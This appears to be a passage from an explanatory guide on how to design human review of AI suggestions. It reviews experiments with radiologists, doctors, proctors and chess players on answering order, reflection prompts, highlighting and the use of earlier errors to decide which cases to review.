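Professionals doing their own job may behave differently from laypeople guessing at carbohydrates. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output and could then revise it. The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the right answer, and deliberately chose many images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

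The AI gave each finding a confidence score and put a red flag on those that scored 60% or more. A finding scored at 58% is almost as likely to be real as one scored at 61%, so a jump in reported findings at the threshold shows the effect of the flag itself. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%, so answering first roughly halved the jump.

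The anchoring occurred mostly with non-critical findings. When the AI flagged one of these, 76% of diagnoses in the machine-first group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the person-first group. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into critical findings, which would mean that the order matters least when reviewers are already careful.

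The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses after seeing the AI's, about 5% of those that differed from it. The pathology experts changed their answers much more, perhaps because they were estimating a number and could move partway toward the AI's answer, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no diagnosis.

Overall accuracy was 91% with the machine first and 90% with the person first, too small a difference to establish with 19 people. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The findings on which radiologists normally agree are more informative. When the AI was right about these, the machine-first group was right 96% of the time and the person-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. These differences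 are also small, but they are in the same direction as in the experiments with laypeople.

Answering first did not measurably lengthen the work. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individuals varied from about one minute to more than six, which could hide a real difference. The person-first group still felt slowed down, and rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They called the AI useful on 17% of images, while the other group did so on 36%.

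The machine-first radiologists also made better use of disagreement in one respect. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the person-first group. Seeing the conflict early seems to have made them less sure, whereas radiologists who had already finished their reading tended to treat the AI's output as an interruption. Radiologists may behave differently at work, because these experimental readings did not affect any animal's treatment and provided only one image per patient and no medical history.

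Professional pride could add to the problem. *The Devil's Advocate*, a study of AI timing with 30 experienced specialists in rehabilitation medicine, argues that late advice leads doctors to compare it directly with what they have already decided. This makes any contradiction more obvious, which can feel like a threat, particularly to senior doctors whose standing depends on deciding for themselves. A hospital could reduce that threat by keeping doctors' provisional answers private, though none of these experiments tested this.

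The order matters for written reflection too. In *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned students in an online programming course to reflect before an AI-generated hint, to reflect after it, or to receive the hint alone. Students who reflected before the hint wrote better reflections but were less satisfied with the hints, and their immediate performance was no different. The quality of people's written reflections and their satisfaction are therefore both weak evidence of how good their decisions are.

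### When the machine has to come first

In many systems, the machine has to answer first. A bank cannot ask its staff to judge every payment before the fraud detector runs, because the detector's purpose is to pick out the few that a person should examine. Reviewers therefore know, before they examine a payment, that the detector has flagged it as suspicious.

Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, describes how strong this effect can be. Lee works on security for the Duolingo English Test, an online exam used for university admissions and visas. Trained proctors review recordings that software has flagged for possible cheating. The researchers attached fabricated alerts for copying out text to recordings of honest test takers and mixed them into the proctors' normal work. The proctors, who scored above 90% on their regular accuracy checks, upheld half of the false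 alerts.

The team then changed the instructions but not the software. The machine still answered first, but the new rules described its alert as preliminary and required proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. Proctors then rejected 71% of fabricated alerts, up from 50%, and 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%. Because the two sets of instructions were used one after the other, without random assignment, something else may also have changed in between.

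If both kinds of mistake count equally, the new instructions help only when more than about 16% of alerts are false. At that level, the 21-point gain on false alerts balances the 4-point loss on genuine ones. Lee reports a false-positive rate of 1% for the detector, which is the share of honest sessions it flags, not the share of alerts that are false. If the detector catches three quarters of cheats and 20 people in 1,000 cheat, it raises 15 genuine alerts and about 10 false ones, so 40% of alerts are false and the instructions help. If 100 people cheat, it raises 75 genuine alerts and 9 false ones, and the instructions do slightly more harm than good. The exam's owners may still want them, since wrongly accusing an honest student is arguably worse than missing a cheat.

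A machine can also go first by sharing information instead of a verdict. In *It Depends on the Timing*, a chatbot gave teams working on a new product information critical to their decision, in either the first or the second half of the discussion. Teams that received it early made better decisions. A designer who hides the software's label to avoid anchoring therefore has no reason to hide the patient's age or an earlier scan.

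### Independent answers and a tie-breaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the person's and the machine's answers apart until the end. They reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again.

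Berger and colleagues simulated the new arrangement from answers that people had given without AI, so nobody in these datasets worked under it. For each case, they took every possible pair of people and compared the first person's answer with the machine's. If the two matched, that was the decision, and if they differed, the second person's answer settled it. The researchers then compared the results with the decisions people had made after seeing AI advice.

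The independent arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points. In a further comparison with AI that explained its advice, the independent arrangement did better in 11 of 16 conditions, about equally well in two and worse in three.

The two arrangements differ in how they settle disagreements. The machine was right and the person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in 13. The table applies the average rates from the paper to these cases.

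| Disagreement | Cases per 100 | Right decisions after seeing advice | Right decisions with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right, person wrong | 21 | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
| Machine wrong, person right | 13 | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their own answers. They accepted the machine's contrary answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. The tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend, yet sided with the machine in more than half of the cases where the machine was wrong, because people and machines often found the same cases hard. In those cases, having the person and the machine answer independently was 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people advice. It was more accurate overall because the machine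 was right in 77% of cases.

Agreement can also hide errors. The machine was wrong in about 23 cases out of 100, and the first person disagreed with it in only 13 of them. In the other ten or so, the person agreed with the machine's wrong answer, which would be accepted without a second look.

*Judge first, then ask* draws on the reanalysis to recommend writing down your own answer before opening the AI's, but the reanalysis supports this advice less than it might seem to. In three of the ten datasets, people had already written down their own answers before they saw the AI's and updated theirs. The independent arrangement still beat them, by 4.6 points on fake videos, 4.7 on one of the skin cancer tasks and 5.8 on rearrests. In those tasks at least, the improvement must have come from having a fresh person settle the disagreement instead of the one who had already answered.

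Some of the advantage may also come from adding another person's judgement. A fairer test would give the same extra labour to people working with AI advice, for instance by calling in a colleague whenever someone rejected the machine's answer. Berger and colleagues did not run this test. Their simulated tie-breakers also judged the case without knowing that anyone had disagreed, whereas a senior doctor called in to settle a dispute would usually know.

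The arrangement needed an average of 1.20 to 1.49 people per case, depending on the dataset, which is well short of double the labour. Across the ten datasets, that comes to about 340 tie-breaking judgements per 1,000 cases, or nearly eight for each extra correct decision. That ratio ranged from six or seven for predicting rearrests to about 110 for judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, where the gain was close to zero.

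### Matching the order to the reviewer

Asking for a person's unaided answer makes sense only if that answer is good enough to add something. For the tie-breaker arrangement, the requirement can be worked out. Let p be each person's chance of being right and m the machine's, and assume that their errors are unrelated. The final answer is right whenever at least two of the three are right. Compared with using the machine alone, the arrangement gains the cases where the machine is wrong and both people are right, and loses those where the machine is right and both people are wrong:

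gain over the machine alone = (1 − m)·p² − m·(1 − p)²

This is positive when the square of each person's odds of being right, p / (1 − p), is larger than the machine's odds, m / (1 − m). If the machine is right 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so each person needs odds better than 3 to 1, which means being right more than 75% of the time. If the machine is right 99% of the time, each person needs to be right about 91% of the time. When people and machines find the same cases hard, each person will usually need to be more accurate than this.

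In one of the ten datasets, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without AI they were right 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the machine, so a human tie-breaker would be barely better than a coin toss. Showing people the machine's answer together with its accuracy gave results 6 points better than the independent arrangement. These participants needed to accept more of the machine's advice, and a forcing design that made them trust their own judgement would have had the opposite effect.

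If a trainee cannot tell a fracture from a normal shadow, making her answer before the machine adds a full reading to every case and gives her a poor answer to defend. It may help her learn, but sending doubtful images to someone who can read them is safer for the patient. With an experienced doctor, it is better for her and the machine to answer independently, provided that she is accurate enough, her department can spare a colleague to review disagreements, and the errors prevented are serious enough to justify the extra readings.

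The colleague who breaks the tie should be one of the stronger readers. In the five datasets where Berger et al. could rank people by unaided accuracy, pairing a weak first reader with a strong tie-breaker beat AI advice by 17 points. With a weak tie-breaker, everyone did 1 to 3 points worse than with AI advice.

A doctor with no colleague to call can either see the software's label first, or write down her own answer and update it after seeing the label. Writing her answer first protects her better when the software is wrong, but she benefits less when it is right. Which is better depends on how often the software errs on her cases and whether she would ever change her written answer. The veterinary radiologists almost never did, and a doctor who behaves like them gains little from the software.

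## Choosing what the prompt asks for

Whether a prompt comes before or after the machine's answer, it has to ask for something. The request determines what the reviewer must do in her head, and how easily she can get past the prompt without doing it. For the doctor with the X-ray, these are the main options:

| Request | What she has to do | How she can comply without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | Return to the image and decide whether her reading still holds | Glance at it and click |
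| List evidence for | Name the findings that support her reading | Repeat what she already believed |
| List evidence against | Search for findings that do not fit | Write "none" |
| Name an alternative | Think of another explanation for what she sees | Name one that she does not take seriously |
| Answer a question | Check one particular thing, such as the edge of a vertebra | Guess |
| Justify in writing | Put her reasoning into words that someone else could follow | Paste a stock phrase |
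| Inspect a highlighted area | Examine a place that another person or a program has picked out | Agree with whatever the highlight implies |

The requests also differ in how much information they give her about the case. "Look again" gives her none, so any correction has to come from her own knowledge and what she sees in the image. A highlighted area shows her where to look, and a question about one vertebra shows her what to look for. Such hints may help a reviewer who would not have found the error alone, but their value depends on how well the person or program chose them.

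### Four kinds of second look

In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020) compared four of these requests. Their participants were 167 doctors in Bern who had just sat the Swiss certification exam in internal medicine. Each doctor read eight written cases and diagnosed each one as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy. After each initial diagnosis, the doctor saw the case again and gave a final one.

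One group got no further instructions. The other groups first had to write down findings for their initial diagnosis, findings against it, or both. Two specialists who did not know which group each doctor was in scored each diagnosis as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1). The last column of the table shows the time spent on second looks divided by the gain in score.

| Request | First score | Final score | Time per second look | Time per extra right diagnosis |
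|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 seconds | 66 minutes |
| Evidence for | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Evidence against | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 seconds | 49 minutes |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 seconds | 36 minutes |
| All doctors | 0.22 | 0.26 | 108 seconds | 45 minutes |

Going back to the case raised scores slightly, and the overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains did not differ reliably among the four groups, but the times differed much more clearly. A designer who asks for written evidence can expect to add 30 to 50 seconds to each second look, but cannot count on extra accuracy.

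Some of the four requests may still be better than others, because with only about 40 doctors in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. The times in the last column are just as uncertain. Because of rounding alone, the 66 minutes for doctors without instructions could be anything from 44 minutes to more than two hours.

The results also fit poorly with the theory behind many reflection prompts, because the doctors who listed supporting evidence had the largest gain. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, so Mamede and colleagues expected contrary evidence to help most. Perhaps a doctor who writes down the support for a diagnosis notices how little there is, though the experiment did not test this.

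A much longer procedure may achieve more. In earlier experiments, similar doctors also had to come up with alternative diagnoses and examine the evidence for each. That took five to seven minutes per case and raised accuracy by 40% or more relative to the first diagnosis, about twice the relative gain in Bern. Mamede and colleagues consider the long procedure too slow and demanding for clinical work. It also doesn't work reliably, since the Dublin students gained nothing from weighing two or six alternatives.

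A sensible default is therefore a plain request to look again, with a more elaborate prompt only where local counts show that it produces enough additional corrections. Even the plain request needs the case to be available, so a prompt box that covers the X-ray it asks about is badly designed. Mamede and colleagues cite an experiment in which reconsidering a diagnosis helped doctors who could re-examine the case but not those who had to rely on memory.

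### What hard cases cannot show

Like the Dublin and Hamilton experiments, this one used hard cases, and the average first score was only 0.22. With so few right answers at the start, even frequent changes from right to wrong would barely lower the average score.

If we treat the scores as shares of right diagnoses, ignoring the half marks, a rise of four points could mean that the doctors corrected about 5% of their wrong diagnoses and changed no right ones to wrong, or that they corrected 6% of the wrong ones and changed 3% of the right ones to wrong. In a clinic where 5% of diagnoses are wrong, the first pattern would add two or three right diagnoses per 1,000, while the second would cause a net loss of about 25.

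The doctors in the experiment also knew that their first answers were provisional, so they may have left doubts for the second round that they would have resolved at once with a real patient. No machine had suggested an answer, so the results do not show which request would best help a doctor recover from a misleading label.

### Questions about an AI's plan

When the output is longer than a label, a reviewer has more to check and a designer has more questions to choose from. Many AI tools now write a plan before they produce a document, and the user is supposed to notice if the plan is wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested which question helps people notice.

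They wanted to choose the questions systematically. One approach is a taxonomy, or classification, of questions, and they mention one that Fischer, Schraffenberger and two colleagues published in 2025. It uses Socratic questions, which probe a person's reasoning, and applies them to decisions made with a machine's help. Ghosh and colleagues started instead from the kinds of thinking that a question might produce. They used a framework by the psychologist Diane Halpern, which divides critical thinking into five skills, and designed prompts for two of them:

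- The assumptions prompt aimed at argument analysis. Participants picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own answer.
- The what-if prompt aimed at hypothesis testing. Participants named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.

The experiment involved 214 people recruited online, in sessions of about an hour. Each completed five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted an error in the AI's plan and carried it over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the output was, responded to their prompt, rated the output again and wrote feedback. One group got the assumptions prompt, one got the what-if prompt and one got both, while a control group clicked "Proceed" instead.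 Feedback counted as accurate if it identified the planted error, or if it reported no error when there was none.

The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty outputs and the what-if group the most. The difference between these two groups was the only one in over-reliance that chance could not easily explain. The experiment did not establish that the assumptions prompt led to less over-reliance than no prompt, though readers may infer this from the paper's abstract, which says that the prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance".

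An appendix makes the result harder still to interpret, because its analysis exactly reverses the order of the groups in the main text. After adjustment for the tasks and for differences between participants, accuracy is 33% for the assumptions prompt, 42% for both prompts together, 52% for no prompt and 58% for the what-if prompt. The same analysis also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the unadjusted results show lower accuracy on them. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally swapped right and wrong answers. The paper does not say that this happened, and until someone explains the discrepancy, the experiment is a poor reason to choose either prompt.

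Participants reported about the same overall workload in all four groups. They found the assumptions prompt less mentally demanding than the two prompts together, but rated the combination as more helpful than either prompt alone. The combination did not make them measurably more accurate, so asking people which prompt they found helpful is not a good way to choose one.

The two prompts also differed in how specific they were, as well as in the skill they aimed at. An AI model had written the assumptions prompt's answer options to fit each step of each plan, whereas the what-if prompt used the same template throughout. If the assumptions prompt really was better, its specificity may be the reason.

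The questions also did not reliably produce the intended kind of thinking. When participants described how their prompt had affected them, those in the assumptions group most often described hypothesis testing, and those in the what-if group most often described argument analysis. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the expected pattern did not appear. A taxonomy can help a designer write questions, but the designer still has to find out how people respond to them.

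Interviews with 12 other participants suggest that a useful question can send people back to the source material. One person had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led them back to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information that the source did not contain. Several others who had paid little attention to the source material also returned to it while answering.

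### Critiques beside each suggestion

A prompt can also raise a doubt without requiring an answer. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of "provocations", short critiques that appear beside an AI's suggestions, in a tool for drawing up shortlists. For instance, the AI might suggest ranking charities by how detailed their grant proposals were, and the provocation would be that a detailed proposal does not guarantee success.

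Twelve people used the tool with provocations and twelve without. Each spent a 90-minute session on one task, choosing either charities to fund or bad films for a family evening. There was no right shortlist, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. The people who saw provocations chose more varied shortlists, but the difference could be due to chance. They took about as many actions in the tool as the others (155 against 152) and scored no higher on questionnaires about reflection.

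People who saw provocations were less likely to agree that they had considered that the AI's suggestions might be wrong, the opposite of what the designers wanted. Their median answer was 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4 for the others. They were also more likely to agree that the system "provides security". The questionnaires had dozens of items, so a few differences like these could appear by chance. But people may plausibly have seen a critique next to each suggestion and assumed that the checking had been done for them.

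The experiment was too small to settle much in either direction. Drosos and colleagues calculate that it had only a 47% chance of detecting even a large effect. Their case for provocations rests mainly on what participants said while they worked. One participant had assumed that a bigger grant would do proportionately more good, but began to doubt this after reading a provocation. This shows that a provocation can change someone's thinking, but not how often it does or whether the resulting decisions are better.

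One participant with relevant expertise complained that the provocations only reflected what they already knew. Another tended to ignore any that did not suggest an action. Drosos and colleagues distinguish six levels of "actionability", from suggestions that the software applies automatically to remarks that only make users realise they do not know how to proceed. Neither end of this scale suits oversight very well. If the software applies its own criticism, nobody has taken a second look, and if the reviewer cannot follow up a doubt, she has to ignore it or guess. A critique that names something she can check avoids both problems.

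### Showing people where to look

Highlighting goes further by directing the reviewer to a particular place. The consulting firm Accenture tested it with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Fortune (2024), 140 of Accenture's research professionals wrote two executive summaries using ChatGPT output with varying amounts of highlighting, which marked text as correct or flagged possible errors and omissions. Some highlighting improved accuracy without significantly increasing the time the work took. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* recommends this kind of targeted friction for reviewing generated text.

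However, the highlighting tool was hypothetical, so the experiment tested how people respond to highlights but not whether software can put them in the right places. Placement matters because a reviewer may pay less attention to text without a highlight. Suppose a document contains ten errors and a reviewer normally finds half of them. With highlighting, she finds 80% of the errors the tool marks but only 30% of the rest. If the tool marks six errors, she finds six in total, one more than without it. If it marks four, she finds five, the same as without it. If it marks three, she finds an average of 4.5, fewer than without it.

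*Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, compared alerting chess players to a problem with giving them the answer. Chess suits this comparison because programs play much better than people and can judge the quality of every move. About 300 players from 55 countries played full games. At certain critical moments, a program either showed them the best move or told them only that the position was critical. In other games they had no help.

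Both kinds of help were better than none. Showing players the best move improved the immediate decision more, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. When the program only told them to pay attention, that decision improved less, but they also played better in later moves. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of recommended moves from the attention signals alone. Weaker players got less, presumably because they can know that a position is critical and still not know what to do about it.

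Poulidis and colleagues think that recommended moves made the players put in less effort, which left them unprepared when the help stopped. The players decided quickly when they had the answer, which fits this explanation. But the recommended moves may also have led them into positions they didn't understand. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong program picks its best move on the assumption that equally strong moves will follow, which a person may fail to find. Players should think before they see the answer if the cause is lost effort, but they need recommendations that suit their ability if the cause is unfamiliar positions.

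Besides prompting chess players to think, the attention signal showed them which moments were critical, because it came from a program that could identify those moments. That information is valuable in itself. A box that opens after every X-ray doesn't give the doctor any such information, so the chess results don't support using one.

An AI's reasons can persuade people to follow its recommendation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) asked 228 people, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 entries to a competition for health projects. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with the AI's reasons. The reasons made no reliable difference on objective criteria, but on subjective ones people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons.

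Subjective criteria have no agreed right answers, so following the AI more often was not necessarily a mistake. But it shows the risk in a prompt such as "Read the AI's explanation before you decide". The designer may intend the prompt as a check on the recommendation, but the reviewer may read the explanation as a fluent argument for accepting it. More encouragingly, records of mouse movements showed that people who engaged more deeply with the AI's output on subjective criteria overruled it more often. However, people choose how deeply to engage, so those who already disagreed with the AI may have spent longer looking for its mistakes.

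### Writing reasons for a reader

A designer can also ask the reviewer to supply the reasons herself. A trial in American primary care suggests that the effect may then depend on who will read them. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied 248 clinicians in 47 practices over 18 months, aiming to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help, such as colds and acute bronchitis.

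In some practices, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections had to explain why. The software displayed a notice that their explanation would appear in the patient's record. If they left it blank, the record would show "no justification given". They could also cancel the order without writing anything.

In the practices with this prompt, the prescribing rate fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell in practices without any of the trial's interventions, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the prompt accounts for about 7 percentage points of the fall. Another prompt suggested alternatives to antibiotics but did not ask for reasons. It was associated with a fall 5 points larger than in the practices without interventions, but that difference could be due to chance.

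These clinicians probably knew that antibiotics don't cure colds. The prompt changed the consequence of prescribing them anyway, because colleagues might now read a weak excuse. But the trial had no group of clinicians who wrote reasons only for themselves, so its results don't separate the effect of having an audience from the effect of having to write. It also counted only prescriptions that were very likely to be inappropriate, whereas in most oversight work nobody knows beforehand which of the reviewer's options is wrong.

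It therefore matters which decision requires a written explanation. The antibiotic prompt made the worse option more work, and doctors could avoid that work by cancelling the order. Many review systems do the reverse, letting the reviewer accept the machine's output with one click but requiring her to type an explanation if she overrides it. This gives her a reason to leave errors alone, because correcting them takes more work and exposes her to criticism. If a hospital wants written reasons, it should ask for them equally often whether the doctor agrees or disagrees with the software, or ask only for the decision that would do more harm if wrong.

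### Rewriting a weak prompt

If the doctor has read the X-ray as "no fracture", the box could replace "Are you sure?" with this:

*Follow the edge of each vertebra. Click on any line or break that you cannot explain as a normal shadow, or choose "none seen".*

To answer honestly, she has to look at the image again, so it must stay visible. The wording tells her what to look for without suggesting that she or the software is wrong, and either answer takes one click. If she marks a spot, a colleague can check it, and a later scan can show whether she was right. She can still choose "none seen" without looking, but the hospital can compare those answers with later scans too.

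A reading of "fracture" can be wrong in a different way, so it needs a different question. The box could ask her to click on the line she took for a fracture and say whether it continues beyond the bone, as the shadow of an overlapping structure might. A radiologist should write both questions, and the hospital should count corrections and reversals before it relies on either.

Neither wording helps the trainee who cannot tell a fracture from a normal shadow. The box would have to give her some of the knowledge she lacks, for example by showing a healthy vertebra and a fractured one next to the image.

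## Using earlier errors to choose which cases to review

Even a well-worded question still appears after every X-ray, including the many that the doctor has read correctly. A second look does more harm than good below the break-even error rate, so the hospital would do better to show the question only for images that doctors often misread. Earlier errors are the obvious way to identify those images.

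The doctor may have seen the software mislabel earlier images, which helps her judge when to trust it. Or she may have misread images herself, which helps the hospital see where she needs help. Either kind of experience can make a prompt more or less useful.

### How much one error should count

Suppose the doctor thinks the software's error rate is equally likely to be 3% or 20%. If it mislabels the first image she checks, the chance that the error rate is 20% rises from 50% to 87%. If it labels the image correctly, the chance falls only to 45%. It would take about ten correct labels in a row to cancel out one mistake. People who react more strongly to a machine's failures than to its successes may therefore be judging it accurately.

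The reaction does harm when it spreads to dissimilar cases. A mistake on an elderly patient's brittle spine justifies looking harder at other brittle spines, but it gives little reason to doubt the label on a healthy twenty-year-old's. A doctor who becomes suspicious of every label will reject more correct ones and may not catch more wrong ones. According to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module for people who use AI at work, this happened in a trial by Puppart and Aru. A short lesson in AI literacy did not significantly reduce students' over-reliance, but it did make them ignore more of the AI's correct recommendations.

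A record of the doctor's own errors over several months can show that she tends to miss one kind of fracture, which she may not have noticed herself. But hearing about a single mistake can unsettle her while she reads the next image.

### Three wrong suggestions in a row

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether errors at the start of a job change how people check the rest. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

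The first three figures were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones, and only these seven counted towards the results. The experiment also varied two other things. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

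Neither the first three figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference to how many errors people later accepted, how many correct figures they rejected or how accurate they were overall. The sample was large enough to reveal a two-point difference in accuracy between people who had to type corrections and people who did not, so any effect of the early errors on accuracy was probably small.

Having to type the correct value made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to click, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. The abstracts of the paper and its journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), mention that people accepted more wrong figures but not that they rejected fewer right ones.

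The omission matters because the mix of cases was unusual, with four wrong figures for every three right ones. Accuracy could hold steady only if the drop in the share of right figures rejected was about a third larger than the rise in the share of wrong figures accepted. If a machine is usually right, the same change in behaviour would improve overall accuracy but let more of the machine's errors through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those errors are. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the figures and another supply the corrections, so that nobody avoids work by accepting an error.

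The participants' views of AI mattered more than the early errors. About 1,200 of them had completed a questionnaire on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more wrong figures and were more accurate, although they also rejected more right ones. The researchers measured these attitudes but did not change them, so this does not show that making people more sceptical would help.

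The mix of cases also made it easier to score well by distrusting the machine. Rejecting all seven figures would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting them all. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, rejecting everything would score 5%.

Suspicion also could not make up for a lack of knowledge. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. Only 21% of participants accepted a figure that looked wrong but was right under those rules.

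### Why other experiments found an effect

In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues reported on students who searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. This reluctance is usually called algorithm aversion. It goes beyond the reasonable loss of confidence calculated above, because these people turned down the better of two forecasters.

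A person who distrusts a machine may check its output more closely or may simply ignore it. Experiments on training have measured checking directly.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the system missed, while the others only received a warning that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses monitored the alarms more carefully afterwards and overlooked fewer faults. But they did not check the diagnoses more carefully, and followed wrong ones about as often as the others.

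In a related experiment from the same laboratory, the failures in training were wrong diagnoses, and participants did then check diagnoses more thoroughly. The experiments were small, but together they suggest that people learn to watch the function they have seen fail. Training on missed fractures might therefore do little to prepare the doctor for false alarms.

Practice that includes failures may reduce a particular kind of mistake, but it does not guarantee that people will avoid it, even when the practice matches the failure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

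There are several possible reasons why three wrong emissions figures had no comparable effect:

- **Feedback.** The participants never learned whether their answers were right. If someone catches each error 77% of the time, they will catch all three only about 46% of the time, and an error they miss teaches them nothing. Some people in the other group will also have rejected right figures and believed that they had caught the AI in a mistake. The two groups' impressions of the AI therefore differed less than the figures they saw.
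- **Length of exposure.** The ten tables took about nine minutes. After the first three, everyone met four errors in seven tables, so by the end one group had seen seven wrong figures and the other four. Both had good reason to be suspicious.
- **Salience.** A wrong number in a table has no visible consequences, whereas a missed fault can disrupt a simulated plant. The sheer number of errors is a less convincing explanation, because three out of three is as bad as a short record can be.
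- **Ease of checking.** The emissions table was on the screen, so participants could check each figure without deciding how far to trust the AI. A person who has to choose between two forecasts has little except the forecasters' records to go on.

Feedback and ease of checking seem the most likely explanations, but neither is complete. People's general attitudes to AI still predicted how well they did, so trust evidently mattered even when they could check every figure. An experiment could measure how much feedback contributes by telling half of the participants after each table whether the figure was right.

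### After the reviewer's own mistake

People usually take longer to respond just after making a mistake, which psychologists call post-error slowing. They have studied it mainly in laboratory tasks that require a quick button press, where people often know at once that they pressed the wrong button.

People can slow down after a mistake for at least two reasons. They may become more cautious and wait for more evidence before they respond, which should make the next response more accurate. They may also be distracted because part of their attention is still on the mistake, which slows them without improving their accuracy and may even reduce it. Surprise seems to contribute too, because people can also slow down after a correct response when correct responses are rare.

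After an error, people tend to be both slower and less accurate on the next item if it appears almost immediately. With a longer gap, accuracy usually recovers, and in some experiments it improves. Responding more slowly after an error is therefore not enough to show better judgement.

These results apply only loosely to the doctor, who may learn of a missed fracture days later from a colleague. But they are still a reason not to open the box on the next image after she learns of a mistake. She may still be thinking about the old case, and her mistake makes an error on the next image more likely only if the two have something in common, such as the type of fracture or the same exhausting part of a night shift. The hospital would do better to record what kind of image she misread and prompt her when that kind comes up again.

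### Error history by type of case

Suppose the hospital follows up 1,000 readings from its emergency department. Of these, 800 are of younger patients, and the doctors got 3% of them wrong. The other 200 are of older patients with brittle bones, whose old and new fractures are hard to tell apart, and the doctors got 20% of those wrong.

As in the earlier example, the doctors fix 20% of their wrong readings on a second look and make 2% of their correct ones wrong, so the break-even error rate is about 9%. Each second look takes 30 seconds.

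| Where the box opens | Corrections | Reversals | Net change in right readings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | 12.8 | 18.7 | −5.9 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Younger patients only | 4.8 | 15.5 | −10.7 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Older patients only | 8.0 | 3.2 | +4.8 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Opening the box only for older patients adds about five correct readings per 1,000 images and takes a fifth of the time. A hospital that looked only at the average error rate of 6.4% would decide against the box.

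A high error rate is not enough, though, if the doctors cannot see those fractures even on a second look. At the same reversal rate, the doctors would have to correct at least 8% of their wrong readings of these images for the box to break even. For younger patients they would have to correct about 65%, far more than the reflection experiments have achieved.

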